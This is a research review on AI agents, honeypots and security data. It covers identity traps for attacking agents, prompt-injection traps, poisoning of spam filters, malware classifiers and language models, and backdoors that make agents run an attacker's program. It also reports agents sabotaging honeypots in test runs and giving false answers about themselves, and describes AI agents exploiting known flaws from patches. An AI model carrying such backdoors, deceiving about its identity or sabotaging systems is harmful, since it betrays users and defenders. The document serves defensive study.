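Publication also helps people who build scanners, because they can search for the published text and test their own systems with it. A scanner that looks only for plain words could still miss encoded text, although Fetterman argues that text aimed at AI is always detectable because it must be readable. In Tracebit's early tests, models decoded a context bomb with simple encoding and triggered it in about 90% of cases. To handle such text, a scanner would have to decode it before searching or, as Fetterman recommends, treat everything in the file as evidence and never as an instruction.

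It is harder to show that published traps led AI developers to make their models more resistant. Models have become better at rejecting injected instructions, but this work began before Palisade's honeypot and Mantis. In April 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to prioritize trusted instructions. Developers also had a much stronger reason to do this, because ordinary users ask agents to read websites and documents written by strangers. More resistant models will protect defenders' scanners but also make injection traps less useful against attackers who use those models.

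### Traps that do not give the agent instructions

*Say Shibboleth*, published in November 2026, describes deception as "a depreciating asset" because a technique becomes less effective as people learn about it. Its co-authors include Pasquini, who helped build Mantis, and Reworr, who helped build Palisade's honeypot. Both now favour traps that contain no injected instructions.

These traps collect information from an AI agent by requiring it for access to a service the agent is trying to use. For instance, a fake server might release login keys only to a visitor that states which AI model it uses and writes a short record of a planned change. Both requirements look like ordinary bureaucracy. If the agent gives a false model name, the defender can compare its writing with samples from known models.

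The researchers compared this with a standard prompt injection that asked agents to identify themselves. Five models attacked each version of the server three times. Agents gave their model's true name in 14 of 15 runs with the ordinary-looking requirement, but in none of the 30 runs with two versions of the injection. Every agent that encountered the injection recognised it during the attack. In 12 of the 21 runs where the server's name had not already revealed the experiment, the agent then called the machine a honeypot or trap because of the injection.

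The agents still responded to the injection 27 times with blank or false answers. Those responses would have been enough to suggest that an AI was present, which is all Palisade's honeypot is designed to detect. The researchers also used a published injection without adapting it to these models. A better one might have worked more often, although they suspect it would resemble their own trap.

The system identified the right model among 15 candidates in at least 90% of runs when it used both the stated name and the writing style. An attacker can weaken this identification by telling the agent to lie. In a test with six models, this instruction cut the accuracy of stated names from 95% to 8%, but the accuracy of writing style alone fell only from 81% to 77%.

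These traps could still be useful to attackers even though they avoid injection. *Say Shibboleth* compares them to telemetry manipulation because both change an agent's behavior through plausible surroundings rather than orders. Hypothetically, an attacker could set up a similar service, though it would work only if a defender's investigating agent interacted with it. Knowing which model the defender used would help the attacker choose text that made it refuse.

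Defenders can also keep their model away from the attacker's text. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to study a web application before an attack and plan fake pages and credentials for it. During the attack, a program with fixed rules watched for anyone who touched the fake pages or credentials and sent that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. This version used no language model while the attacker was active, so the attacker could not inject instructions into one.

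The defence cut the number of real applications that Opus 4.8 compromised from 26 to five on 40 tasks. For ARTEX, the number fell from 20 to none, though only 31 of its runs with the defence were valid. ARTEX often had a working exploit but used it on the copy. The main danger was an exploit that reached the real application before the program had identified the attacker. The experiment made identification easier by giving each attacker its own connection. On the internet, an attacker could change address and start again as a new visitor.

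Roh and colleagues also tried a version in which a language model read the attacker's recent requests and added new decoys. This brought back the risk of injection. It also cost a median of almost $2 more per attack. Against ARTEX, it did not perform significantly better than the fixed program on the outcomes where the two could still differ.

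## Can attackers corrupt the data that defenders learn from?

Misleading text in a log affects a defender's model while the model processes that log. If the defender later trains a model on the log, the effect can last as long as that model is in use. Honeypot logs are especially risky because intruders determine almost everything in them, including the passwords, the commands, the uploaded files and the order in which they appear.

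Most machine-learning methods assume that training examples come from a neutral source or from someone who wants the model to learn. Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) pointed out in *Paragraph* that a security model often has a "malicious teacher" instead.

### What poisoning can achieve

An attacker who poisons training data can usually add only a limited number of examples, so the attacker looks for those that will be most useful after the defender trains on them. If D is the clean data, P is the set of added examples and G is the attacker's gain from the finished model, the attacker chooses P to make G(model trained on D and P) as large as possible. The formula does not require the added examples to be false or mislabeled.

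An attacker who corrupts the training data may teach the model to treat something malicious as harmless, so that it misses an attack, or to treat an innocent party as malicious, so that it raises a false alarm. The attacker could use false alarms to cut off a competitor, or cause so many that the defender turns the system off.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A backdoor in a malware classifier usually causes it to miss any malware that contains the trigger. Backdoors are hard to find because the model behaves normally in tests that don't include the trigger.

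### Misleading a model with correct labels

Some of the earliest experiments involved worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. In the mid-2000s, researchers built systems that wrote signatures automatically by comparing worm traffic with ordinary traffic. Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006) noted in *Misleading worm signature generators using deliberate noise injection* that these systems typically took their suspicious traffic from a source that made mistakes, such as a honeynet (a network of honeypots). An attacker could exploit those mistakes by crafting non-worm traffic that the system would label as a worm.

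More accurate labelling would stop that attack, so Newsome and colleagues asked what an attacker could do if every label were correct. They tested Polygraph, a signature generator they had built. One version of Polygraph looked for byte strings that appeared in every captured copy of a worm, and its signature matched only traffic that contained all of those strings.

The attacker can add 400 meaningless strings, or red herrings, to every copy. Polygraph finds them in all its samples and includes them in the signature. The attacker then leaves one string out of every new copy, so the new copies no longer match the signature. When Polygraph captures a new copy and corrects the signature, the attacker leaves out another string, and can do this 400 times.

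In a simpler version, the attacker does not need to watch for new signatures. Each copy of the worm includes each red herring with probability *p*. If there are *α* red herrings and the defender has captured *s* copies, about *αpˢ* red herrings will appear in all the captured copies and enter the signature. A new copy escapes unless it contains all of those red herrings, so the expected share of new copies that escape is 1 − *p*^(*αpˢ*). With 400 red herrings and a probability of 0.995, a signature based on 200 captured copies would still contain about 147 red herrings, and 52% of new copies would escape. Newsome and colleagues tested this version with a real exploit for a web server, and the results matched the formula.

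The paper also simulated a worm spreading among a million vulnerable machines while the defender monitored 1,000 addresses. Without red herrings, the worm infected about 5,000 machines before Polygraph had the five samples it needed. The worm infected 305,000 machines when it included red herrings at random and 330,000 when it dropped them one at a time. The simulation favoured the defender by assuming that every new signature reached every machine instantly.

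Another version of Polygraph gave each string a score and set its threshold from legitimate traffic. Red herrings did not work against it because they only made the worm look more suspicious. But the attacker could take strings from an uncommon kind of legitimate request and put a few in each copy of the worm. A legitimate request that contained all these strings could then score higher than the worm, so the defender would have to block innocent users or let the worm through.

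Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, made SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads, flag legitimate mail as spam. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. A victim would correctly label the attack messages as spam, but they also contained tens of thousands of ordinary words. After training on them, the filter treated those words as signs of spam.

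The best attack message is the one that most increases the expected spam score of the victim's next legitimate email. In SpamBayes, adding a word to the attack never lowers that score. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim should therefore include as many words as possible, but one who expects the victim to receive a particular email needs only the words in that email.

Nelson and colleagues added 101 messages, each containing 90,000 common words, to a spam filter's training set of 10,000 messages. The filter then misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The attack made up only 1% of the messages but a much larger share of the text. At 2% of the messages, it contained more than six times as many words as all the clean mail.

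An attack on a particular email could be much smaller. For example, a company could try to hide a competitor's bid from a customer by sending them spam that named the competitor and its products. When the attacker correctly guessed 30% of the words in the target email, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets.

Security companies train malware classifiers on files from services that accept submissions from anyone. Several antivirus programs label those files, so an attacker can't simply upload malware and label it safe. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer et al., 2020) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a classifier without controlling the labels.

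In their method, the attacker adds the same unusual combination of details to a set of harmless programs and submits them. Antivirus programs correctly label them safe, and the classifier learns from those labels to associate the combination with safe files. The attacker then adds the combination to malware so that the classifier will mistake the malware for a safe file.

Severi and colleagues chose the details using a technique that estimates how much each feature of a file pushes a classifier towards "malicious" or "safe". The most effective attack combined influential features with values that were weak evidence either way, so a small number of examples could change the classifier's decision.

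Researchers poisoned 6,000 of 600,000 training files, or 1%, by altering eight of the 2,351 features that the classifier examined. The poisoned classifier then caught less than 3% of malware with the same alterations, though a classifier trained on clean data had detected all of it. The poisoned classifier's false-alarm rate changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

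That result depended on the attacker being able to change any feature, which is unrealistic because many changes would break a program. Severi and colleagues built a tool that could change 17 features in real Windows programs. Limited to those features and without access to the target classifier, the attacker reduced detection of marked malware to about 55%. The changed malware kept its malicious behaviour in only 61 to 66% of cases, but an attacker with many programs could discard the broken ones.

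### How many examples does a language model need?

Language models learn from far more data than these classifiers, but poisoning them may not take proportionally more text. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that a simple backdoor needed about the same number of poisoned documents in small and large models. If an attacker had needed to control a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%, the amount required would have grown with the training set.

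Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally.

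The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training data, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. Clean text probably does little to dilute this kind of backdoor because it doesn't contain the trigger phrase, so it provides no examples of normal text following it. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models can learn from fewer examples. But in a separate test, further training on clean text did slowly weaken a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

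The same pattern held in fine-tuning, which is closer to how a company would adapt a language model to its security records. Souly and colleagues trained an existing model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

An intruder could benefit even from a backdoor that only makes a model produce gibberish, because it could make a log-reading assistant fail whenever a certain phrase appeared. However, Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a basic language model into an assistant.

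Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this with a more dangerous backdoor. They trained models on poisoned text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger made an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. When 0.1% of the initial training text was poisoned and the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest model did this at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. A rare string of characters worked on only 10.5% of prompts.

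This attack used far more than 250 documents. Judging by Hu and colleagues' figures, 0.1% was about 500,000. When they tried 2,500 documents with the rare string, the final agent ran the attacker's command on 1.4% of prompts. The exact rate is uncertain because it comes from a single training run, but the attack was clearly much weaker.

Larger models were more vulnerable. With the file-path trigger, the attack worked on 13.1% of prompts in a model with 600 million parameters, 51.9% in one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% in one with 4 billion. Nobody has shown that the trend continues in frontier models, which are much larger.

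*SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar threshold for agents that learn a hidden action during fine-tuning. In 161 training runs on one small model, the model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, regardless of the amount of clean data. Backdoors became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples. The attacker also had to keep poisoned examples from outnumbering clean ones, because otherwise the agent might perform the action without the trigger.

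Further training on clean examples can weaken a backdoor without removing it. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), clean fine-tuning reduced an ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% in one model and 49% in another. A backdoor designed to persist still worked 80% and 74% of the time.

The figure of 250 documents applies to one simple behaviour in models trained from scratch on general text, so it is not a sound estimate for security models in general. Severi and colleagues used 6,000 files to attack a different kind of model, a malware classifier that examines fixed features.

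The count may also matter less when clean data contradicts the poison. The ordinary words in a spam attack also appear in legitimate mail, so more legitimate mail would tend to correct a spam filter's mistake. Clean data can't correct a trigger in this way if only the attacker uses it. An attacker may therefore find it harder to make a model distrust a well-known company than to teach it a secret trigger.

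Another difference is that the researchers put their poison directly into the training sets, while an intruder has to get it there through a honeypot. The defender may then remove duplicates, discard unusual records, or label records in a way the intruder didn't expect. Removing duplicates might reduce a thousand nearly identical sessions to a single training example. No published experiment appears to follow poison from a honeypot through all these steps to a finished model.

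An attacker would have little difficulty sending enough false records. A honeypot such as HIVE-AI receives thousands of requests within weeks, so another thousand would not stand out. Records of AI attackers are much scarcer. Palisade has confirmed so few agents in its honeypot that someone who sent a few dozen of their own could supply most of an early dataset. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend that honeypot operators begin collecting data on AI agents and that organisations pool what they find. Pooling would add genuine examples, but it would also spread false ones to more defenders.

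### False reports and sabotaged honeypots

Attackers can corrupt threat intelligence without affecting a trained model. In the case from Palo Alto Networks, attackers got security firms blocked by feeding the firms' domain names to honeypots, exploiting the assumption that anything seen in a honeypot is suspect. This caused the same kind of false alarm as the attack on SpamBayes, but through a blocklist.

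Written reports are another target because some systems automatically extract facts from them, such as which group uses which program. The survey *NLP-Based Techniques for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers used GPT-2, an early language model, to write fake reports and corrupt one of these systems. Newer models write far more convincing text, so fake reports are now hard to spot by their style.

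The most effective poison Hu and colleagues tested was ordinary prose that stated a false rule as fact, such as a technical note explaining what to do when a certain file path appeared. With the file-path trigger, it worked on 92.7% of prompts, while imitation conversations that demonstrated the same behaviour worked on 3.2%. Threat reports also tell readers what a sign means and how to respond, so a false report could be effective poison too, although Hu and colleagues did not test one.

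The survey also cites a report by McAfee's research team of poisoning on VirusTotal, a service where people submit suspicious files for antivirus programs to scan. This case and the blocked security firms are evidence that people have put misleading material into shared security data, but neither is known to have made a trained model fail. The backdoors in malware classifiers and language models were produced in laboratory experiments, and there is no confirmed public case of an attacker disabling a working security model by poisoning it through a honeypot.

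An attacker who recognises a honeypot can also tamper with it directly. Cordeiro and colleagues examined the code of three honeypots and gave their Rouxii agents ways to sabotage them. One of them, GasPot, accepted a command to rename its simulated petrol station without checking who had sent it. Later visitors saw the new name until someone changed it again or restarted the honeypot.

Cordeiro and colleagues call this "intelligence corruption", but they changed only what the honeypot displayed. They did not show that the false name reached a threat report or a training set. The most direct harm might be to future data collection, since an attacker could use the name to warn other visitors that the machine was a decoy. GasPot's lack of protection is partly deliberate, because it imitates old equipment that had none.

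The attack on Conpot, the fake industrial controller, could leave a gap in the data. A malformed message trapped one part of the program in an endless loop, which kept the other parts from running. Conpot still accepted connections, so a simple check would show it as working, but it no longer answered requests. It also recorded nothing about the failure. An operator could mistake the gap for a period without attacks, and a model trained on the records would learn nothing about that period.

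The researchers could freeze a Cowrie session until it timed out. They also bypassed a filter meant to stop the honeypot from contacting its own host, but a separate error prevented the connection. Cowrie's developers have since fixed these problems in the main version of the code.

When equipped agents had identified a honeypot and had the option to sabotage it, they did so in 655 of 663 cases. Unequipped agents did so in 140 of 195. Cordeiro and colleagues report an overall success rate of 67%. The prompt described the work as an authorised test and the attack programs were already written, so these figures measure the agents' willingness to use a known method, not their ability to find a new one.

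### What defences cost

One defence is to record where each example came from (its provenance) and to trust some sources more than others. *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems* (2018) proposes checking reputation before a system accepts information from public sources. According to the 2023 survey, the researchers trained their checker on 1,206 Reddit posts, using details of the posts and their authors. An attacker could still build a good reputation or take over a trusted account.

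Provenance is less helpful with honeypots because no visitor can be trusted. The defender knows which sensor produced a record, but not whether the intruder was behaving naturally. Provenance is still worth recording because a defender who discovers corrupted data can use it to find and remove everything from the same source.

A defender could also require several independent sensors to report something before using it. This would stop an intruder from corrupting a shared blocklist through a single honeypot, but it would also discard reports of attacks aimed at only one organisation, which may be the most important. An attacker who had mapped the sensors, as in the simulations by Bethencourt and colleagues, could still send the same false information to several of them.

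Defenders can also cap how much data each source contributes. If the limit is five sessions per address, an attacker needs 200 addresses to insert 1,000 sessions. That would stop a casual attacker, but not someone who controls a large network of hijacked computers. The cap would also remove many real records of the busiest attackers. There appear to be no published measurements of the drawbacks of applying either sensor checks or source caps to honeypot data.

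Blocklist operators could easily check domains against a list of well-known legitimate ones before blocking them. This might have kept them from blocking the security firms, but it would offer less protection to a small company that nobody had thought to include.

Defenders can also look for harmful examples during training. Nelson and colleagues trained small spam filters with and without each new message, then rejected the message if it caused too many mistakes. This caught every message in their dictionary attacks and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against attacks on a particular future email, because the emails used to measure the damage did not resemble the target. The method requires several training runs per message, which is practical for a small spam filter but not for a large language model.

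In another test, adjusting the filter's thresholds stopped it from putting legitimate mail in the spam folder, but it then labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when the attack made up only 1% of the training messages.

Severi and colleagues tested three methods of removing poison from a malware dataset and measured how many clean files a defender would lose in the process. Clustering flags suspiciously tight groups of files, spectral filtering removes files that stand out along the main direction of variation in the data, and an isolation forest flags files that are easy to separate from the rest. The dataset contained 300,000 harmless files and 6,000 poisoned ones, and the attacker could change only the 17 features. The classifier was the same one that had missed almost all marked malware in the unrestricted attack.

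| Attack | Defence | Poisoned files removed | Harmless files lost | Marked malware detected before defence | After defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | Clustering | 3,372 | 93,430 | 56% | 71% |
| Conspicuous | Spectral filtering | 961 | 44,999 | 56% | 67% |
| Conspicuous | Isolation forest | 6,000 | 11,480 | 56% | 99% |
| Blended in | Clustering | 1,607 | 115,282 | 83% | 84% |
| Blended in | Spectral filtering | 328 | 45,000 | 83% | 79% |
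| Blended in | Isolation forest | 204 | 8,927 | 83% | 84% |

The isolation forest removed all the conspicuous poison, along with about 4% of the harmless files. It found hardly any of the poison that resembled normal files, but that attack was also much weaker, since the classifier still caught 83% of the marked malware. An attacker may therefore have to choose between poison that works well and poison that is hard to find.

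This good result for the isolation forest also depended on which features it was given. Severi and colleagues assumed that the defender would expect the attacker to use the most influential features, so they ran it on only 32 of those. When they ran it on all the features, it found about 1% of the poison.

Filtering text for a language model is harder. Hu and colleagues note that if a small amount of poison is enough to corrupt the model, a filter would need to catch nearly all of it, and false statements in ordinary prose contain few obvious signs of an attack. Testing the finished model may not help either, because their largest backdoored models chose the right command on ordinary command-line tasks about as often as a clean one.

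They therefore consider it more practical to check what an agent does than to rely on clean data. A company can run the agent in isolation, give it only the permissions it needs, and require a person to approve risky commands. These measures take time and make the agent less independent, but they work even if the company doesn't know the trigger. They also limit the damage from prompt injection. If a security assistant has no permission to download and run programs, a backdoor like the one Hu and colleagues planted cannot take over the analyst's computer.

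## Can data gathered for defence train an offensive model?

Attackers can benefit from defenders' data without corrupting it. Defenders publish descriptions of software flaws, patches, threat reports and captured malware so that others can protect themselves. An attacker can give the same material to a language model during an attack, or train a model on it beforehand.

Training a model on data takes much more work than giving it a document to read, but it may teach the model a method that also works on other targets. A document mainly helps with the flaw or attack it describes. The evidence about documents is better because researchers can easily repeat a task with and without one. Most of these experiments used public records of software flaws, so they are only indirect evidence about data from honeypots.

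### Exploiting a flaw from its public record

An early experiment suggested that a short public description of a software flaw could decide whether an AI attack succeeded. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a web browser, a command line and other tools, and asked it to exploit 15 known flaws in real software. Fourteen came from the CVE list, a public catalogue of software flaws. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) with the descriptions and one (7%) without them. Nine other models, including GPT-3.5, exploited none.

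The agent exploited 87% of the flaws in at least one of five attempts. A single attempt succeeded 40% of the time, with each successful exploit costing about $8.80. The agent could also search the web, so it may have used a flaw's description to find more detailed accounts of it.

Without the descriptions, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five cases but exploited only one of those. The descriptions therefore probably helped it exploit flaws as well as find them. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4 is long obsolete and 15 flaws are too few for a precise estimate.

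A year later, Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) automated the process on a much larger scale in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*. Their system, CVE-Genie, starts with a CVE record and collects the linked advisories and fixes. It then rebuilds the vulnerable version of the software, writes an attack that demonstrates the flaw, and creates a program to check that the attack worked. Separate agents do these jobs while others look for mistakes.

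CVE-Genie reproduced 428 of 841 flaws published between June 2024 and May 2025, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. For 231 of these, there was no published demonstration for it to copy. It did best on software libraries, reproducing 73% of flaws, and poorly on desktop applications, reproducing 18%. Many of its failures came from rebuilding the software, which an attacker might not need to do if the victim's server were already running a vulnerable copy.

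Ullah and colleagues also tested which parts of a record mattered. They chose 15 flaws that the system could reproduce consistently with full information, then withheld parts of that information. The system reproduced 11 without the security advisory, 10 without the repair, and nine with only the short description. Because they had chosen flaws the system could already reproduce, the results could not improve, and chance may explain part of the drop.

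Information that helps an attacker can remain in a program's tests even when the security advisory is removed. In one case, a Python library crashed when it received deeply nested input. Without the advisory, CVE-Genie worked out the attack from a test the library's developer had added to check the fix. A good test of a fix often has to include the input that caused the problem.

### Learning about a flaw from its repair

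Attackers have reason to study repairs, or patches, because many users install them late. In Linux, a patch may appear in the public source code dozens of days before it reaches the versions people run. Anyone who can turn the patch into an attack during that time can use it against systems that are still vulnerable.

In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They used 100 flaws that security researchers had already shown to be exploitable. An agent running on GPT-5.1 Codex Max received each patch and a working copy of the unpatched kernel, with no internet access. It triggered 56 of the flaws, spending an average of 19 minutes and $4 on each attempt. Retrying the failures brought the total to 64.

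Developers normally attach a message to a patch to explain the change. Without these messages, the agent triggered only 39 flaws. The messages helped most when they described how to trigger the problem. But 13 patches had messages that did not mention a triggerable problem, and the agent triggered six of those flaws with or without the message. A vague message may therefore give little protection when the code is public.

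The agent succeeded on 52% of flaws patched after the model's training data ended and 59% of earlier ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Memorised exploits therefore probably don't explain most of its success. However, the agent only had to crash the kernel, and an attacker would have to do much more to take control of a machine.

Many companies release patches only as compiled programs, without source code. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the compiled versions of a program from before and after a patch, with function names and other helpful labels removed. The agents had to find the flaw, trigger it, and use it to steal a secret from a server running the old version.

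OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 triggered 88 of 100 flaws and stole the secret in 20 cases. Claude Code with Opus 5 triggered 85 and stole six secrets, while Kimi Code with K3 triggered 64 and stole none. Compilation therefore did not hide the flaws well, but most attacks went no further than a crash.

Without the patched program, Codex triggered 11 flaws instead of 18 on a set of 20 tasks, and stole two secrets instead of five. When it had the patched program, Codex used it to locate the flaw and to check that its attack worked only on the old version. Wijayadi and colleagues read the records of all 26 successful attacks by Codex and Claude. In 17, the patch led directly to the flaw the agent exploited. In another seven, the patch guided the search less directly, sometimes because the agent decided that the repaired flaw was not useful and looked for a better one.

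Written descriptions helped much less than they had in Fang and colleagues' experiment. On 50 tasks, Codex stole 10 secrets with descriptions and 12 without, and Kimi stole one with descriptions and none without. These agents already had the patched program, which probably gave them much of the information a description would have.

The four experiments with missing information produced these results:

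| Experiment | What counted as success | With the information | Without some of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, 15 flaws | Exploiting the flaw | 13 with a description | 1 with no description |
| Ullah and colleagues, 15 flaws | Demonstrating the flaw | 15 with the full record | 9 with only the description |
| Pu and colleagues, 100 flaws | Crashing the kernel | 56 with the patch and its message | 39 with only the patch |
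| Wijayadi and colleagues, 20 flaws | Stealing a secret | 5 with the old and patched programs | 2 with only the old program |

The effect varies in size, and the last comparison rests on a difference of three tasks, but every experiment found an effect in the same direction. The information came from ordinary defensive work. The results are good evidence that public records help AI agents attack unpatched systems.

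These results are weaker evidence of how the models would perform against a well-defended company. Wijayadi and colleagues turned off the models' safeguards under special access programmes, so an ordinary customer might get refusals. They also left several standard protections out of the main test. When they added these protections to the programs from Codex's 20 successes, Codex succeeded on only two.

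### Rebuilding an attack from a threat report

A threat report may describe a whole intrusion, from the first break-in to the theft of data. Defenders sometimes repeat these steps on their own networks to see whether their alarms go off, a practice called adversary emulation. Writing an emulation scenario by hand is slow, and one well-known public library released only 14 between 2019 and 2025.

*Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to turn reports of attacks into working commands automatically. The system lists what the attacker was trying to achieve, then writes and runs commands for a particular test network. If a command fails, it has the model correct it, up to three times. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system turned 11 reports from South Korea's internet security agency into an average of 27 steps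 each, and 84% of the steps ran after corrections. Each report took a little over three minutes and cost about $0.35.

An outside attacker would gain less than these figures suggest. The system knew the test network's addresses, software and user accounts, and it sent its commands through a program already installed on the target machines. An intruder would have to break in and learn those details first. The generated attacks also included only about half of the techniques in the reports.

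The South Korean reports were unusually useful because they contained real commands and file paths and averaged more than 40 pages. For ten reports from another study, only 33% of the steps ran at first, and 65% ran after corrections. Less detailed reports may explain part of the difference. The improvement suggests that a report does not need perfect instructions if an agent can keep trying.

*An Automated Framework for Extracting Reachable Attack Chains from Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that records what each attack step in a report requires and makes possible, then checks whether the steps fit together logically. For 19 of 20 reports, the check found that the steps led to the attacker's goal. But the system also generated the rules used in the check, and nobody ran the attacks, so the result shows only that the reports contained enough information for a plan that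 was consistent on paper.

In a similar experiment at the security company Trend Micro, Flores, Huq and colleagues used Claude Opus 4 and a programming tool to recreate espionage malware from the company's own published analysis of it (*Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?*). The model produced code in Python and then in C. The code resembled the original as far as the analysis allowed, but turning it into a working tool still required expertise.

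The experiment covered one report and did not measure how well the code worked, so it is weak evidence about how much such reports help. The evidence that criminals read them is stronger. Leaked discussions from the Conti ransomware group mention public security posts, and Flores and colleagues say that attackers use such posts to learn about defenders' techniques.

Someone who rebuilds a group's malware from a published report could also get that group blamed for an attack, if investigators identify attackers mainly by their methods and code. Flores and colleagues still argue that the benefits of publishing such reports outweigh the risks. Their company publishes them, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but showing that its own report could help someone write malware went against its interests.

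### Training a model on vulnerability records

Training on public records of real flaws can greatly improve a model's ability to trigger flaws, a skill that attackers need. In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a system that turns such records into training tasks. They used it to train a model called OpenAegis and tested the model on this skill.

The records come from CVE entries and two collections of flaws in open-source software, OSS-Fuzz and ARVO. For each flaw, CyberFactory needs the program as it was before and after the repair. ARVO provides both versions. A CVE entry usually gives only a range of affected versions, so CyberFactory has to find the repair and rebuild both versions.

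The defender's repair makes it possible to mark answers automatically. An input passes if it triggers the flaw in the old version but not in the repaired one.

CyberFactory then removes CVE tasks that existing models can solve directly, so the remaining tasks are hard enough to be useful. A teacher model, GLM 5.2, reads code, runs tools, tries inputs and learns from failures, following a general written procedure for analysing flaws. Yang and colleagues kept the runs that passed the checks and used them to train an existing model, Qwen 3.5. They also created tasks in which the model repairs a flaw or answers a security question. Answers to the questions had to come from a trusted source, such as a test result or a published report.

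The main test was CyberGym, in which a model receives a program's source code and a description of a flaw and must trigger that flaw. All the models had the same tools and one hour per task. The model solved 29.6% of the tasks before training and 58.1% afterwards. The trained model also outperformed its teacher, which solved 43.3% without the written procedure.

OpenAegis seems to have learned a way of working as well as facts about particular flaws. It received no written procedure during the test but followed much of the one its teacher used. It searched more systematically than Qwen 3.5 and checked its results more often before submitting them. A model that learns a procedure could apply it to flaws that no record describes, but CyberGym did not test this because it provided a description of every flaw.

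The improvement may be smaller on entirely new software. CyberGym is built from the same collections of flaws that supplied part of the training data, and any overlap would inflate the score. The test also ended when the model triggered the flaw, so it did not measure whether the model could exploit it. In Wijayadi and colleagues' experiment, even the best agent could use fewer than a quarter of the flaws it triggered to commit theft.

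Yang and colleagues did not train separate models on each kind of task, so their results can't show whether learning to repair flaws or answer questions made the model better at triggering flaws. Training on triggering flaws could account for the whole improvement. The researchers also left a full evaluation of repair and question answering for future work, so it is unclear how much the training helped with more purely defensive tasks.

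Few criminals could afford to repeat this training, which ran on 256 specialised processors. They may not need to, because the training tasks are public and someone could use them to train a smaller model. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAegis carries risks and say that users' intended purposes should be checked.

### Releasing millions of malware files

Malware collections pose a different risk because the files in them may already be usable in an attack. Researchers need these files to build and compare malware classifiers, but companies tend to keep their collections private. EMBER, released in 2018, became the first standard public dataset for this purpose. It provided features of 1.1 million files, such as measurements and other details taken from each one, but not the files themselves, so nobody could run the malware from the dataset.

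This made EMBER safer but limited what researchers could do with it. *SOREL-20M* (Harang and Rudd, 2020) points out that researchers could not easily invent new features or study how attackers might realistically alter a file to evade detection. Simple classifiers also scored almost perfectly on EMBER, so it was hard to measure further progress.

SOREL-20M, from the security companies Sophos and ReversingLabs, provided features for nearly 20 million files and copies of 9.9 million malicious ones. Its makers changed two values in each malicious file so that it would not run. The files were otherwise complete, so the change probably protects better against accidents than against a skilled attacker. The makers withheld the harmless files because other companies might own the rights to them.

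Harang and Rudd explain how they disarmed the files but do not argue in the paper that the release would be of little use to attackers. One argument for that view is that attackers already had other sources. According to *EMBER2024* (2025), VirusShare now offers more than 41 million malware files for download. Another is that the files in SOREL-20M were at least 20 months old when the dataset was released, so vendors had had time to update their security products to detect them.

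That argument is convincing for the malware itself, but less so for the rest of SOREL-20M, which included ten trained classifiers. An attacker could test altered malware against them privately, much as Pearce and Landers tested words on their copy of Proofpoint's filter. Evading an old public classifier would not guarantee evading a commercial product, but it could be useful practice.

### What defensive models learn about attacks

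Training data for a model that recognises attacks has to cover how those attacks work. IBM designed CyberPal 2.0, a group of small models, for jobs such as investigating alerts and analysing threats. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (Levi, Ohayon and colleagues, 2026) describes how the models' training data was built from public security sources. Some examples use a detection rule to explain how to spot an attack. Another is a question about the skills needed to carry out a particular attack.

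A document written for defence can also be useful for offence. But knowing which skills an attack requires is very different from being able to carry it out. Levi and colleagues tested their models' security knowledge and analysis, which improved by 7 to 14% on average, but did not test their ability to break into systems.

Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) took a different approach to the last stage of training Foundation-Sec, one of the security models in the Honeyquest test. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* describes how they started with a version of Meta's Llama that Cisco had already trained on a large collection of security text. They then taught it to hold conversations and follow instructions, but chose not to teach it new facts about security.

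Their reasons mainly concerned accuracy and testing rather than attackers. Earlier research suggested that adding new knowledge at this stage makes models produce more false information. Large amounts of security text also made it harder to tell whether a model had learned general skills or just the material in the tests. For example, they found that one public training set overlapped heavily with two standard tests of threat analysis because its makers had built it from those tests.

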